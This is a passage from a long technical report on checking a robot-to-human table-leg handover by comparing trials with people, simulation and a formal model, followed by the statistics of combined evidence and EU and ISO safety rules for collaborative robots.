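| Robot missed the pull | 7 of 98 (7.1%) | 32 of 491 (6.5%) |
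| Robot missed the hand position | 3 of 98 (3.1%) | 21 of 491 (4.3%) |

The simulated and real robots' overall success rates match more closely than their rates for each kind of failure. The simulated robot dropped fewer legs and missed fewer pulls than the real one, but it missed more hand positions, and these differences partly cancel out. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match in the totals makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is.

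The rate of missed hand positions may be too high because the researchers applied the 3.1% from the trials, which is a rate per handover, to each reading. A handover can involve more than one reading. Chance could also explain a difference of this size.

The new simulations also revealed a fault that nobody had considered. In one run, the monitor returned no result, and the log showed that the robot's program had crashed. Its connection to the software that plans the arm's movements had timed out, and the program had no code to handle a timeout. A fault this rare could easily have been missed in 100 trials with people.

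The crash may never happen on the real robot, since running a simulator puts a different load on the computer. But further trials could not rule it out, so the researchers cautiously treated it as a real fault with a probability of 0.2%.

### Repairing the formal model

The researchers first replaced their guesses about the sensors with the rates from the trials. The modelled robot now always detected the worker's gaze, and it detected the pull with a probability of 92.9% and the hand position with a probability of 96.9%. PRISM still calculated a success rate of almost 100%.

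In the trials, the robot failed to detect the pull in 7.1% of handovers. The model used this figure as the chance of missing the pull at each reading, and allowed the robot to try again after a miss. It also treated the readings as independent. A worker who pulls too gently at one reading will probably still be pulling too gently at the next, so a second reading helps much less than the model assumed.

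The researchers changed the model so that each sensor reports only once per handover, which lowered the success rate to 90.0%. They then added the 2% chance of dropping the leg and the 0.2% chance of a crash.

| Version of the formal model | Success rate | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed sensor rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% | 42,960 |
| Measured sensor rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% | 31,120 |
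| One reading per sensor | 90.0% | 15,614 |
| With dropped legs | 88.2% | 15,615 |
| With dropped legs and crashes | 88.0% | 15,623 |

The more realistic model was about a third of the original's size, although more realistic models usually have more states. It shrank mostly because the researchers removed the repeated readings and the sensor errors that never occurred in the trials.

The final answer is easy to reproduce by hand. For a handover to succeed, the program must not crash, the robot must not drop the leg, and it must detect both the pull and the hand position:

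0.998 × 0.98 × 0.9286 × 0.9694 ≈ 0.880.

If engineers wanted only the success rate, they could calculate it from these four numbers without a model checker. Three of the numbers come from the trials, so the model's agreement with the trials is not independent evidence.

The exact match with 88% is also partly luck. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the robot sometimes misses both the pull and the hand position in the same handover, which never happened in the trials. This makes the calculated rate slightly too high, at 88.2%. Including the crash, which also never happened in the trials, lowers it to 88.0%.

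The repaired model still differs from the real robot in when the leg is dropped. In the model, the robot drops the leg only at the end, after all three sensor checks have succeeded, whereas the real robot dropped it while picking it up or carrying it. This does not affect the success rate, but it would matter for other questions, such as how likely the robot is to warn the person before a leg falls, which Webster and colleagues suggest calculating.

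Engineers can avoid initial guesses by building the formal model from simulation data. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues did this in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) for five robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom, using 1,000 runs of a simple simulator and ten of a more realistic one. But a formal model built this way inherits the simulator's mistakes, so comparing the two cannot reveal them. If the Bristol and Liverpool researchers had taken BERT 2's grip failure rate from their first simulator, both methods would have given the same wrong rate of 20%.

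### The other requirements

Webster and colleagues also checked their other seven requirements with each method, but did not try to reconcile the results. The table shows how often the robot met each requirement in the runs that tested that requirement.

| Requirement | Trials with people | Simulation | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready | Never tested | 53 of 53 | 100% |
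| Hand over the leg if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| Decide within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| Always release the leg, decide not to, or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not in the model |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not in the model |
| Move the hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Never tested | Not in the model |

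The evidence is weakest for the requirement that the robot keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready, although a robot that violates this requirement could drop the leg on someone's foot. No trial tested it, because the volunteers were ready every time.

The simulations did not really test it either. The simulated person was ready in all 500 runs, but the monitor counted the person as ready only if all three sensor checks succeeded. In the 53 runs in the table, therefore, a sensor missed something that a ready person was doing. These runs show that the program acts on its sensor readings, but not what happens when a sensor wrongly indicates that a person is ready.

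The formal model's 100% follows largely from an assumption. The trials contained no unready people, so they provided no data on how often a sensor falsely detects a pull, a gaze or a hand. The researchers set this rate to zero, so the modelled robot can never mistake an unready person for a ready one. If a worker looks at the leg and touches it without pulling, a single false pull signal could make the real robot drop it.

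Differences in how the methods determined that a person was ready also explain the different results for handing over the leg. In the trials, observers judged that the person was ready in 98 handovers, and the robot let go in 88 of them (90%). In the simulations, the robot let go every time the sensors indicated that the person was ready. The model checker's formula used the person's actual state and gave 88.0%, because it also counted dropped legs and crashes as failures.

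Elsewhere in their paper, Webster and colleagues give another formula for this requirement that applies only once the robot's own checks have succeeded. In the repaired model, about 98% of runs would satisfy it, since only a dropped leg could violate it. The same English sentence can therefore give a result of 88%, 90%, 98% or 100%.

The results for the time limit differ for a similar reason. In the formula, "decide" means that the robot tries to let go within two seconds after its checks succeed, a limit the researchers chose after consulting the robot's users. A crash happens before the checks, so it cannot violate the formula, but in simulation it counted as a failure to decide.

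PRISM calculated a 99.8% probability of meeting the requirement that the robot always releases the leg, decides not to or times out. The researchers suspected that the crash accounted for the missing 0.2%. They added it to the permitted outcomes, ran the check again and got 100%, which confirmed the cause. PRISM's exact output was 0.9999999999999993, and the researchers attributed the difference to rounding, as they did with a similar figure behind the 100% for the time limit.

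The formal model contains no distances or speeds, so it could not express the last three requirements in the table. Adding distances and speeds would have made the model larger and perhaps too slow to check. The researchers suggest relying more on simulation and trials for such requirements.

The robot broke its initial speed limit in 20 of 98 trials (20%). The paper's text gives the number of violations as 78, but its table shows that 78 is the number of trials in which the robot kept to the limit. The robot sometimes moved too fast while resetting, presumably depending on its starting position. The same fault occurred in 63 of 500 simulation runs (13%). Webster and colleagues call this consistent with the trials, though a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 20.

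The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so the simulations could not test the speed limit for close contact. The leg is long enough for a person to keep that distance, but real people came closer in 90 trials. The robot stayed below the limit each time, according to its own sensors. For checks outside the laboratory, the researchers recommend measuring speed and distance with independent equipment.

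BERT 2 also never closed its hand too near the simulated person in these 500 runs. It had done so in earlier random tests, but in these runs the simulated person always followed the protocol.

Webster and colleagues think they could have reconciled these results too with more time. Where results cannot be reconciled, they suggest claiming only what every method supports. If three methods gave reliabilities of 92%, 93% and 98% for a robot, engineers could say that it is at least 92% reliable. This is reasonable only if the lowest figure is not too high, as it would be if all the methods failed to detect the same fault.

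### A worker who never loses interest

All three final success rates apply to a trained, cooperative person who pays attention throughout. Engineers can represent a less reliable person by changing one number in the formal model. If the worker walks away in 5% of handovers and nothing else changes, the success rate falls from 88.0% to 83.6%. The robot would still reach the 60% target if the worker walked away in up to about 32% of handovers.

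However, a bored worker might also pull more gently or look away from the leg, and the robot would then miss more signals. Webster and colleagues warn that failure rates measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. New trials would have to include distracted people.

### What to change in the robot

The researchers recommend making BERT 2's sensing cope better with sudden movements by the person, and filtering the sensor signals in software so that one event does not register several times. A different hand or different arm movements might help the robot drop fewer legs. They also recommend limiting the robot's speed while it resets itself, and adding code to diagnose and recover from faults such as the crash.

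The four numbers behind the final result show which of these changes would help most to reach the factory target of 95%:

| Failures removed completely | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88.0% |
| Crashes | 88.2% |
| Dropped legs | 89.8% |
| Missed hand positions | 90.8% |
| Missed pulls | 94.8% |
| Missed pulls and missed hand positions | 97.8% |

Even if the robot detected every pull, it would fall just short of the target, so engineers would have to fix at least one other fault.

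Making the robot respond to less force would help it detect gentler pulls, but it would also make the robot more likely to let go when someone bumps the leg. Engineers would first need to test the robot with people who are not ready, which the trials never did. Webster and colleagues do not report trials of an improved robot.

### What the comparison cost

The formal model and the simulations both ran on laptops. Building each version of the formal model took between 37 and 90 seconds on a laptop with eight processor cores. PRISM then calculated the success rate in a fraction of a second. It took 18 to 50 seconds to check each formula about order and time, using about two megabytes of memory. The simulations ran on a smaller laptop at about 80% of real speed, but unlike trials, they can run unattended and on many computers at once.

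The trials took much more of people's time. The volunteers did 48 practice runs between them before the 100 handovers that counted, and afterwards the researchers had to go through the videos and logs to explain each failure.

Webster and colleagues list the extra work of building and correcting several models as a limitation of their procedure, but do not say how many hours it took. They expect to recover some of that effort, because less demanding methods can show where a more demanding one is worth using. For example, before recruiting any participants, they measured how often the robot drops the leg in 100 pick-ups without volunteers. The researchers have also published the formal model, the simulator and the recordings, so engineers studying a similar handover do not have to start from nothing.

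## How much confidence agreement between methods gives

The three methods ended with success rates of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0% for BERT 2's handover. Webster and colleagues conclude that this agreement gives more confidence in the result than any single method could. However, they had used the 100 trials with people to set the numbers in both the simulator and the formal model, and then compared both with the same trials.

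### What the closing match tests

If the volunteers had succeeded in 70 handovers instead of 88, the researchers would have entered higher failure rates, and the formal model would have given a success rate of about 70%. The model and the handover results would have matched at almost any true rate, so the match is not evidence for 88%.

The match does test how the models combine separate failures into a total. The formal model failed this test until the researchers limited each sensor to one reading per handover.

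Different patterns of failure can produce the same overall success rate. The rate is 87.5% if every worker fails one handover in eight, or if one worker in eight always fails and the others never do. After a failure, a second attempt by the same worker would succeed seven times in eight in the first case but never in the second.

A fair test would need data that was not used to build the models. The researchers could write down a prediction, then test it with new people or under different conditions. For example, the formal model predicts that the success rate would rise from 88% to about 95% if the robot detected every pull. Engineers could test this by asking new volunteers to pull firmly. About 150 independent handovers would give them an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates.

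A heavier table leg would be a harder test. The formal model doesn't include weight, so it would predict no change. The simulator would probably predict more dropped legs, in which case at least one of the two would be wrong.

### Ten people or a hundred handovers

Uncertainty in the trial results also carries over to both models. If the 100 handovers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 80% to 94%, so its upper end would be just below the factory target of 95%. But ten people did ten handovers each, and someone who pulls gently once will probably do so again, so the interval should probably be wider.

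The alternative is to treat the ten people as the sample. Their scores were 9, 10, 8, 7, 9, 10, 10, 6, 9 and 10, with an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 1.40. The usual 95% interval for the average of ten values is:

8.8 ± 2.26 × 1.40 / √10 = 8.8 ± 1.0.

This corresponds to a success rate between 78% and 98%.

| | 100 independent handovers | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 80% to 94% | 78% to 98% |
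| Chance of a result this low if the true rate is 95% | About 1 in 230 | About 1 in 14 |
| Research target of 60% | Met | Met |
| Factory target of 95% | Missed | Undecided |

The second interval is rough because there are only ten scores and none can exceed 10. The scores vary nearly twice as much as they would if the handovers were independent, so the 100 handovers give about as much information as 54 independent ones, though the differences between people could be chance. Without the two volunteers who scored lowest, the success rate would have been 94%. Another group of ten might well have produced a rate above 95%.

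More simulations would not narrow either interval, because the researchers adjusted the simulated person's pull to match these ten people and would still not know how typical the ten are. Running 50,000 simulations would only tell them the simulator's own success rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

### A spread is not a margin of error

Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The 0.1 describes how far the methods' results lie from their average, although readers usually take such a figure as a margin of error. The margin of error from the trials is 70 to 100 times as large.

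Luck also contributed to the close match. Even if the simulator's true success rate were exactly 88%, a set of 500 runs would come within 0.2 percentage points of it only about one time in six.

The true rate can be below even the lowest of several estimates, although the researchers suggest using the lowest as a minimum when methods disagree. Suppose that each of three estimates is as likely to be too high as too low. If their errors are independent, all three will be too high one time in eight. If the errors all come from the same data, this can happen up to half the time. For BERT 2, the lowest of the final estimates is 87.8%, but the trials are compatible with a true rate of 78%. Engineers who need a minimum should use the lower end of a confidence interval and state which people and conditions it covers.

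### When a second line of evidence helps

The nuclear industry combined several lines of evidence before anyone had a theory of how much this helps. For example, the safety case for the British power station Sizewell B used two lines of argument about its protection software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, proposed the beginnings of a theory. They call each line of argument a leg, which supports a claim with evidence and assumptions. Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability.

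Suppose tests would leave a doubt *α* of 10% even if all their assumptions were true, and the assessor sees a probability *p* of 10% that the assumptions are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then:

doubt = *α*(1 − *p*) + *p* = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19.

The assessor's confidence is 81%. More tests of the same kind would reduce *α* but not *p*, so confidence could never exceed 90%.

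A second line of evidence, or leg, can increase confidence in a claim if it rests on different assumptions from the first. Let *r* be the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false, and let *α* be the doubt that remains about the claim when a leg's assumptions hold. A cautious estimate gives no extra credit when both legs' assumptions hold, and treats the claim as false when both legs' assumptions are false. The total doubt is then *α*(1 − *r*) + *r*.

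| Relation between the two sets of assumptions | *r* | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|---|
| Always false together | 10% | 81% |
| Often false together | 5% | 85.5% |
| Independent | 1% | 89.1% |
| Never false together | 0% | 90% |

The gain can be larger if the legs differ in kind. Suppose the second leg is a proof that the software has no faults, with a 10% chance that its assumptions are false. Doubt remains only if the proof's assumptions are false and the tests also fail to support the claim, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. Confidence is then 98.1%, compared with 90% from the proof alone and 81% from the tests alone. But a single test failure would refute the proof and leave only the test leg.

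The 98.1% figure requires the assumptions to be independent, which Bloomfield and Littlewood think is unlikely. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they have reason to suspect that they also misunderstood the system when they wrote the specification for the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a historical study which found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though different groups checked one another's work.

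In the handover study, none of the three methods covered false pull signals. A fourth method with the same gap would add no evidence that the robot keeps hold of the leg when the person is not ready.

### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined combining a proof with tests to support the claim that a program fails in no more than one use in 1,000. The proof compares the program with its specification, which may be wrong. The tests rely on an oracle to decide whether the program's responses are correct, and the oracle may also be wrong.

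In one of their examples, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and 4,602 tests without a failure also leave 12%. Together they leave 4.5%. This looks like strong support for using two legs, but it depends on an unusual relation between the two doubts. The paper gives their covariance, a measure of how far they go together, as 0.075. The probabilities that produce the 4.5% actually have a covariance of −0.075, so the specification and the oracle are both wrong less often than they would be by chance. Other values in the same formula give smaller gains:

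| Relation between the two doubts | Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt left by both legs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance −0.075 (the published result) | 10% | 4.5% |
| Independent | 17.5% | 6.9% |
| Covariance +0.075 | 25% | 9.1% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since people who misunderstand what a program should do are likely to get both the specification and the oracle wrong. In that case, the second leg reduces the doubt by only about a quarter.

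Littlewood and Wright also found an idealised case in which a second leg lowers confidence, even though each leg raises it when used alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

In this case, the assessor is almost certain at first that the specification is correct, but thinks only about 1% of programs are free of faults. A faulty program would hardly ever pass a proof against a correct specification, so a successful proof is surprising. One explanation is that the specification is wrong, since under the model's conservative assumption every program passes against a wrong specification. The proof therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to about 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and the 10,006 successful tests provide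 little evidence that the program is correct.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real assessors hold such beliefs, and they suspect that some of the numbers are unrealistic. They found no case in which successful tests lowered confidence after a proof had raised it. But even outside their model, a surprisingly good result can be a reason to suspect the check. In the handover simulations, the robot appeared always to release the leg to a ready person, but only because the monitor used the robot's own sensors to decide who was ready.

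### What disagreement reveals

Supporters of corroborative V&V can reply that its main benefit comes before the methods agree. If two methods give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, even if they share data and assumptions. The handover study supports this reply, although the comparison did not reveal every fault:

| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The formal model let the robot read its sensors repeatedly | Formal model and trials disagreed |
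| The simulated robot dropped far too many legs | Simulator and tests of the real robot disagreed |
| The monitor used the robot's sensors to judge whether the person was ready | Simulator and trials disagreed |
| The formal model had no dropped legs | Researchers watched early simulations |
| The robot's program could crash | One of 500 simulations returned no result |
| The robot moved too fast while resetting | Trials and simulations each showed it |

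The first four faults were in the models and monitors, and the last two were in the robot. Simulation alone would have revealed both of the robot's faults. The comparison mainly improved the models. That is most useful if engineers then use them to study questions that are hard to answer with trials, such as what happens when workers get bored.

The procedure also gives engineers less reason to look for mistakes once the results agree, so errors that cancel each other out, like those in the tuned simulator, can go unnoticed. They can reduce this risk by comparing each type of failure separately and by setting aside some trials until they have finished correcting the models.

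Schwammberger and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "corroborate". In ordinary use, and in the handover study, two pieces of evidence corroborate each other if they are consistent. For the philosopher Karl Popper, a claim is corroborated only when someone has tried to refute it and failed. Schwammberger and colleagues want to apply this stricter standard to automated cars by using simulation to try to refute the assumptions behind formal proofs.

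One of their examples is a British traffic rule that drivers should not cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely. Their formula for a safe gap requires free space at least as long as the car. A simulation could give the car a gap barely longer than itself while a cyclist approaches. If the car pulled out and hit the cyclist, the proof could still be logically correct, but its definition of a safe gap would be wrong.

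They also propose simulating situations in which several rules apply at once. A proof usually covers one rule at a time, and two rules that a car can follow separately may conflict at a junction. Their 2022 paper sets out a plan but reports no results.

For BERT 2, an equivalent test would use a simulated worker who looks at the leg and touches it without pulling, while the sensors in the robot's fingers give noisy readings. If the robot kept hold of the leg, this would be better evidence of safety than another hundred handovers to people who are ready to take it.

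### A robot swarm checked at four levels

Abeywickrama and colleagues applied corroborative V&V to their five cloakroom robots. The robots search at random for small platforms with items on them, then carry these to a delivery area. They must never enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one robot may be in the buffer zone around it.

The researchers checked the rule with a formal model, a simple simulator, a more realistic simulator and five runs of the real robots. The robots broke the rule under all four methods. The model checker produced a counterexample in which a robot enters the forbidden zone at the 11th time step.

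This agreement was easy to get, because the robots wandered around an area less than four metres across and nothing kept them away from the exit. It was also hardly needed, since one real robot in the forbidden zone is enough to show that the swarm breaks the rule. The researchers think it is mainly useful for helping developers justify the cost of a change.

The methods agreed much less on how long the robots spent in each zone:

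| Average time per 200-second run | Realistic simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

If the rule had allowed up to 60 seconds in the forbidden zone, the simulated swarm would have passed on average and the real one would have failed. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movement and to small inaccuracies that build up during a simulation. They expect the differences to shrink over many runs, but say that running enough physical tests would cost too much. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but not a consistent error in the simulator. The measurements of the real robots were also incomplete, because the tracking cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot under a platform.

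The study led to one design change. The designers gave the simple simulator a separate state for dropping off an item after the verification engineers pointed out that it lacked one. The other changes are still proposals. A Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit could signal the robots to stay away. The formal analysis showed that robots in the simple simulator were avoiding obstacles more often than doing their job, so the researchers plan to add random time limits to avoidance.

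### What combining methods saves

Littlewood and Wright ask whether a fixed budget is better split between a proof and tests or spent entirely on more tests, but they leave the question open. Nobody appears to have measured whether combining methods finds more faults for the same effort.

The closest evidence is about trials saved. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined real and simulated tests of robot arms that had learned to handle objects. They ran a small number of real trials, reproduced each of them in simulation, and ran many more simulations. The estimated success rate is:

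average of all simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 88% of all runs. In 20 paired trials, it succeeds 18 times and the real robot succeeds 16 times. The simulator is too optimistic by 10 percentage points in these pairs, so the estimate of the real robot's success rate is 78%. The researchers also calculate a confidence interval that remains valid even if the simulator is inaccurate.

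This method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach a similarly narrow interval, although in one example the simulator was too far from reality to save any trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for robots that do delicate work, on the grounds that a few real trials are unreliable on their own.

A simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed only if it tends to fail in the same trials as the real robot. Suppose both fail 12% of the time. With a large number of simulations, the combined estimate is more precise than the real trials alone only if the paired results differ in fewer than about 11 of 100 pairs. If the simulated and real failures were unrelated, they would differ in about 21. BERT 2's simulator matched the overall success rate almost exactly, but the researchers did not pair its runs with particular real trials, so nobody knows whether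 the results would differ in few enough pairs to improve the estimate.

Pairing is also harder when a person takes part, because the simulated person has to move as the real one did. The BERT 2 recordings, for example, do not show exactly how hard the volunteers pulled.

To measure faults found instead of trials saved, researchers could plant known faults in a robot's program and give several teams the same number of hours to find them. Some teams would use only trials, some only simulation and some a combination. The planted faults would have to include mistakes about people, such as a robot that releases the leg when someone bumps it, because these are the faults that all the methods can miss.

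## What evidence certification requires

Before a factory in the European Union can use a robot like BERT 2 to hand table legs to its workers, someone must declare that the installation meets the legal safety requirements for machines. This is usually the company that built the installation, and in most cases no outside body checks its evidence beforehand.

### Who vouches for what

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets duties for everyone who makes or sells machines. Together with workplace safety law, it divides responsibility for the handover like this:

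| Party | What it is responsible for | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm, before anyone has given it a task | Declaration of incorporation, assembly instructions |
| Integrator, who installs the task | The finished installation, including gripper, table leg and program | Risk assessment, technical file, declaration of conformity, CE marking |
| Employer | How its own staff use and maintain the installation | Workplace risk assessment, training, supervision |
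| Notified body, an independent assessor | Certain devices and functions with a high risk | Certificate for a sample machine, a single machine or the maker's quality system |

A robot arm without a task counts as "partly completed machinery" because it cannot perform a specific application on its own. The CE marking, a maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, comes only after the integrator finishes the installation. A factory that builds a handover station for its own use has the duties of both maker and employer.

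The integrator also has to tell the employer what the installation is for. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* advises employers to check that they receive a handbook explaining the whole robot cell, its intended use and its limits. Without it, an employer may not know, for example, that the evidence covers only workers without gloves.

A notified body has to assess any safety function with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A safety function is one that protects people and whose failure could increase a risk. BERT 2's program follows fixed rules, so an integrator could normally assess the installation without a notified body. If the robot had a neural network that kept learning and stopped the arm when it detected a hand, a notified body would have to assess that system, but not the rest of the machine. It is unclear from the regulation's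 definitions whether the rule also covers a network that stops learning before it is sold.

BERT 2 probably did not need a certificate, since the regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A factory cannot rely on that exemption, even if it buys the same robot.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the installed application. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both in 2025. The work took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

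The new Part 2 drops the term "collaborative robot", which makers had used for arms designed to work beside people. The introduction to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the identical British edition, gives the reason: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." A collaborative application is an installed robot task in which robot and operator share a safeguarded space. It includes the workpiece, the program and any supporting machinery. A slow, light arm that may be harmless when carrying a box of tissues could be dangerous when carrying a hot metal bolt.

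This change only partly extends checking from the robot to the team. The application includes the table leg, but integrators consider the worker mainly through the intended use and the misuse they could reasonably foresee. They can easily leave out complacency, which builds up slowly.

Part 2 also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 document on robots that share space with people. It has a clause on verifying and validating limits on the robot's force, but the limits themselves and the detailed validation method are in annexes that offer only guidance. The annex on calculating a safe separation distance, by contrast, is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, though following it is voluntary. *Cobot Safety*, an unsigned guide from InMotion, therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it describes force testing as now mandatory for integrators who protect workers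 by limiting the robot's force.

Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes several uses, including medical uses, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. The standard covers a table-leg handover in a factory but not the dressing robot or the Milan group's hospital robots.

### Force, pressure and a trapped hand

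A robot cannot stay away from the worker during a handover, so the integrator has to protect the worker mainly by limiting how hard the robot can hit or press against them.

According to IBF Solutions, separate limits apply to quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot get away, and transient contact, in which it pushes a body part that is free to move.

For the hand, ISO/TS 15066 set a force limit of 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for transient contact. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limits were 190 and 380 newtons per square centimetre. The pressure limits came from a study of the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they may not suit frail or elderly people. InMotion's guide reports that the 2025 edition left the limits unchanged, but an integrator should take the values from the standard itself.

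A simple model in ISO/TS 15066 shows why clamping matters so much. It treats the hand as a spring of stiffness *k*, about 75,000 newtons per metre. If the robot hits it at speed *v*, the peak force is:

*F* = *v* × √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ.

Here *m*ᵣ is the moving mass of the robot and *m*ₕ that of the hand, about 0.6 kg. If an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg travels at 0.25 metres per second, *μ* is 0.57 kg and the force on a free hand is about 52 newtons. A hand lying against a bench cannot move away, so *μ* is the full 10 kg and the force is about 217 newtons, four times as much.

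The same physics complicates measurement, because a force sensor bolted to a bench behaves like a trapped hand and so overstates the force on a free one. ISO/PAS 5672, *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), lets testers measure impacts either with a sensor unit that moves when the robot hits it or with a fixed one whose result they then convert. It also covers the design and calibration of the instrument. Roland Behrens, who led the working group behind the document, says in Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions* that earlier national rules left many points open and partly contradicted each other.

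Suppose the integrator finds that the table leg could trap the back of a worker's hand against the bench. A tester fixes the instrument at that spot and runs the robot's normal program. The instrument records a peak of 217 newtons, as in the model, and then a steady 120 newtons as the robot keeps pressing. The edge of the leg touches an area of half a square centimetre.

| Quantity | Measured | Limit | Result |
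|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 217 N | 280 N | Pass |
| Steady force | 120 N | 140 N | Pass |
| Peak pressure | 434 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² | Fail |
| Steady pressure | 240 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² | Fail |

The robot meets both force limits, but the leg's edge is too sharp. If the factory rounds the edge so that the contact area doubles, both pressures halve and the application passes without any change to the robot. These are average pressures, but a real test has to use the highest local pressure the sensor records.

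An ISO/PAS 5672 measurement applies only to the spot where the tester put the instrument. The document includes no method for finding where contact could happen, so the hazard analysis has to list those places. The document also excludes friction, shearing and falling hazards, so the measurement provides no evidence about a robot's leg landing on somebody's foot.

### European law in December 2026

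As of December 2026, new machines still come under the 2006 Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, and according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the same date applies there. Sellers may keep selling machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before then.

The regulation contains several requirements about people that would have helped in cases described earlier, although cars such as the one in Tempe come under other laws:

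| Requirement | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Avoid a work rate set by the machine | The faster pace in Amazon's robotic warehouses |
| Avoid monitoring that needs long concentration | The operator in Tempe |
| Allow for differences in operators' strength | Volunteers who pulled too gently for BERT 2 |
| Prevent foreseeable human errors from causing hazards | A worker who bumps the leg |
| Prevent pieces that the machine holds from falling | Legs that BERT 2 dropped while carrying them |

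For machines with self-evolving behaviour, makers also have to ensure, where relevant, that the machine responds suitably to words and gestures and makes its planned actions clear to the operator. None of these requirements has a threshold, so an integrator has to decide how long is too long for an operator to concentrate and which errors are foreseeable.

Harmonised standards are meant to fill such gaps. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the British edition of ISO 10218-2 matches its clauses to the 2006 directive, which has no rules on self-evolving behaviour. In September 2026, the Commission was still revising its list of standards for that directive, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

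The EU's AI Act adds further requirements for "high-risk" AI, including some AI used as a safety component in a product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the Act that applies directly. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace safety standards body KAN, reports that this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

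Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers may rely on the standards for the AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. A maker cannot use that standard to show that a camera reliably detects a worker's hand.

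The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani object to the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026). They describe a case in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, the emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows why. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee, and that workers' safeguards are unsettled until 2028.

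The Machinery Regulation's general requirements continue to apply, as EUROGIP points out, so "limbo" overstates the gap. From January 2027, a notified body will have to assess self-evolving safety functions. Machines with these functions must also be able to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year, which partly addresses the complaint about missing records. However, the data is only for demonstrating conformity to a national authority that requests it, so this rule doesn't give the driver or the safety representative access.

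Ståhl and Romani's worry about definitions is harder to dismiss. The Omnibus bases the AI Act's "safety function" on the purpose the provider gives the system, and excludes systems intended only for assistance, convenience or automation. If a learned program decided when BERT 2 lets go of the leg, its maker could call it automation, even though a wrong decision would drop the leg. The Machinery Regulation's definition depends more on what happens when the function fails, so it would be the better basis for the requirements due in 2028.

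The AI Act can also apply directly to other workplace AI. From 2 December 2027, its high-risk rules apply to software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or evaluates their performance. If a robot times each worker's handovers for the manager, the AI rules for its timing software could therefore be stricter than those for the software that controls its grip.

### Care robots and robots that can fall over

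ISO 13482 is the standard closest to the dressing robot. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that support a person's movement. ISO's draft revision extends it to service robots in general. The contact measurements in ISO/PAS 5672 apply to service robots in professional use. They do not formally apply to consumer or medical robots, but testers may use them on these robots if they consider them suitable.

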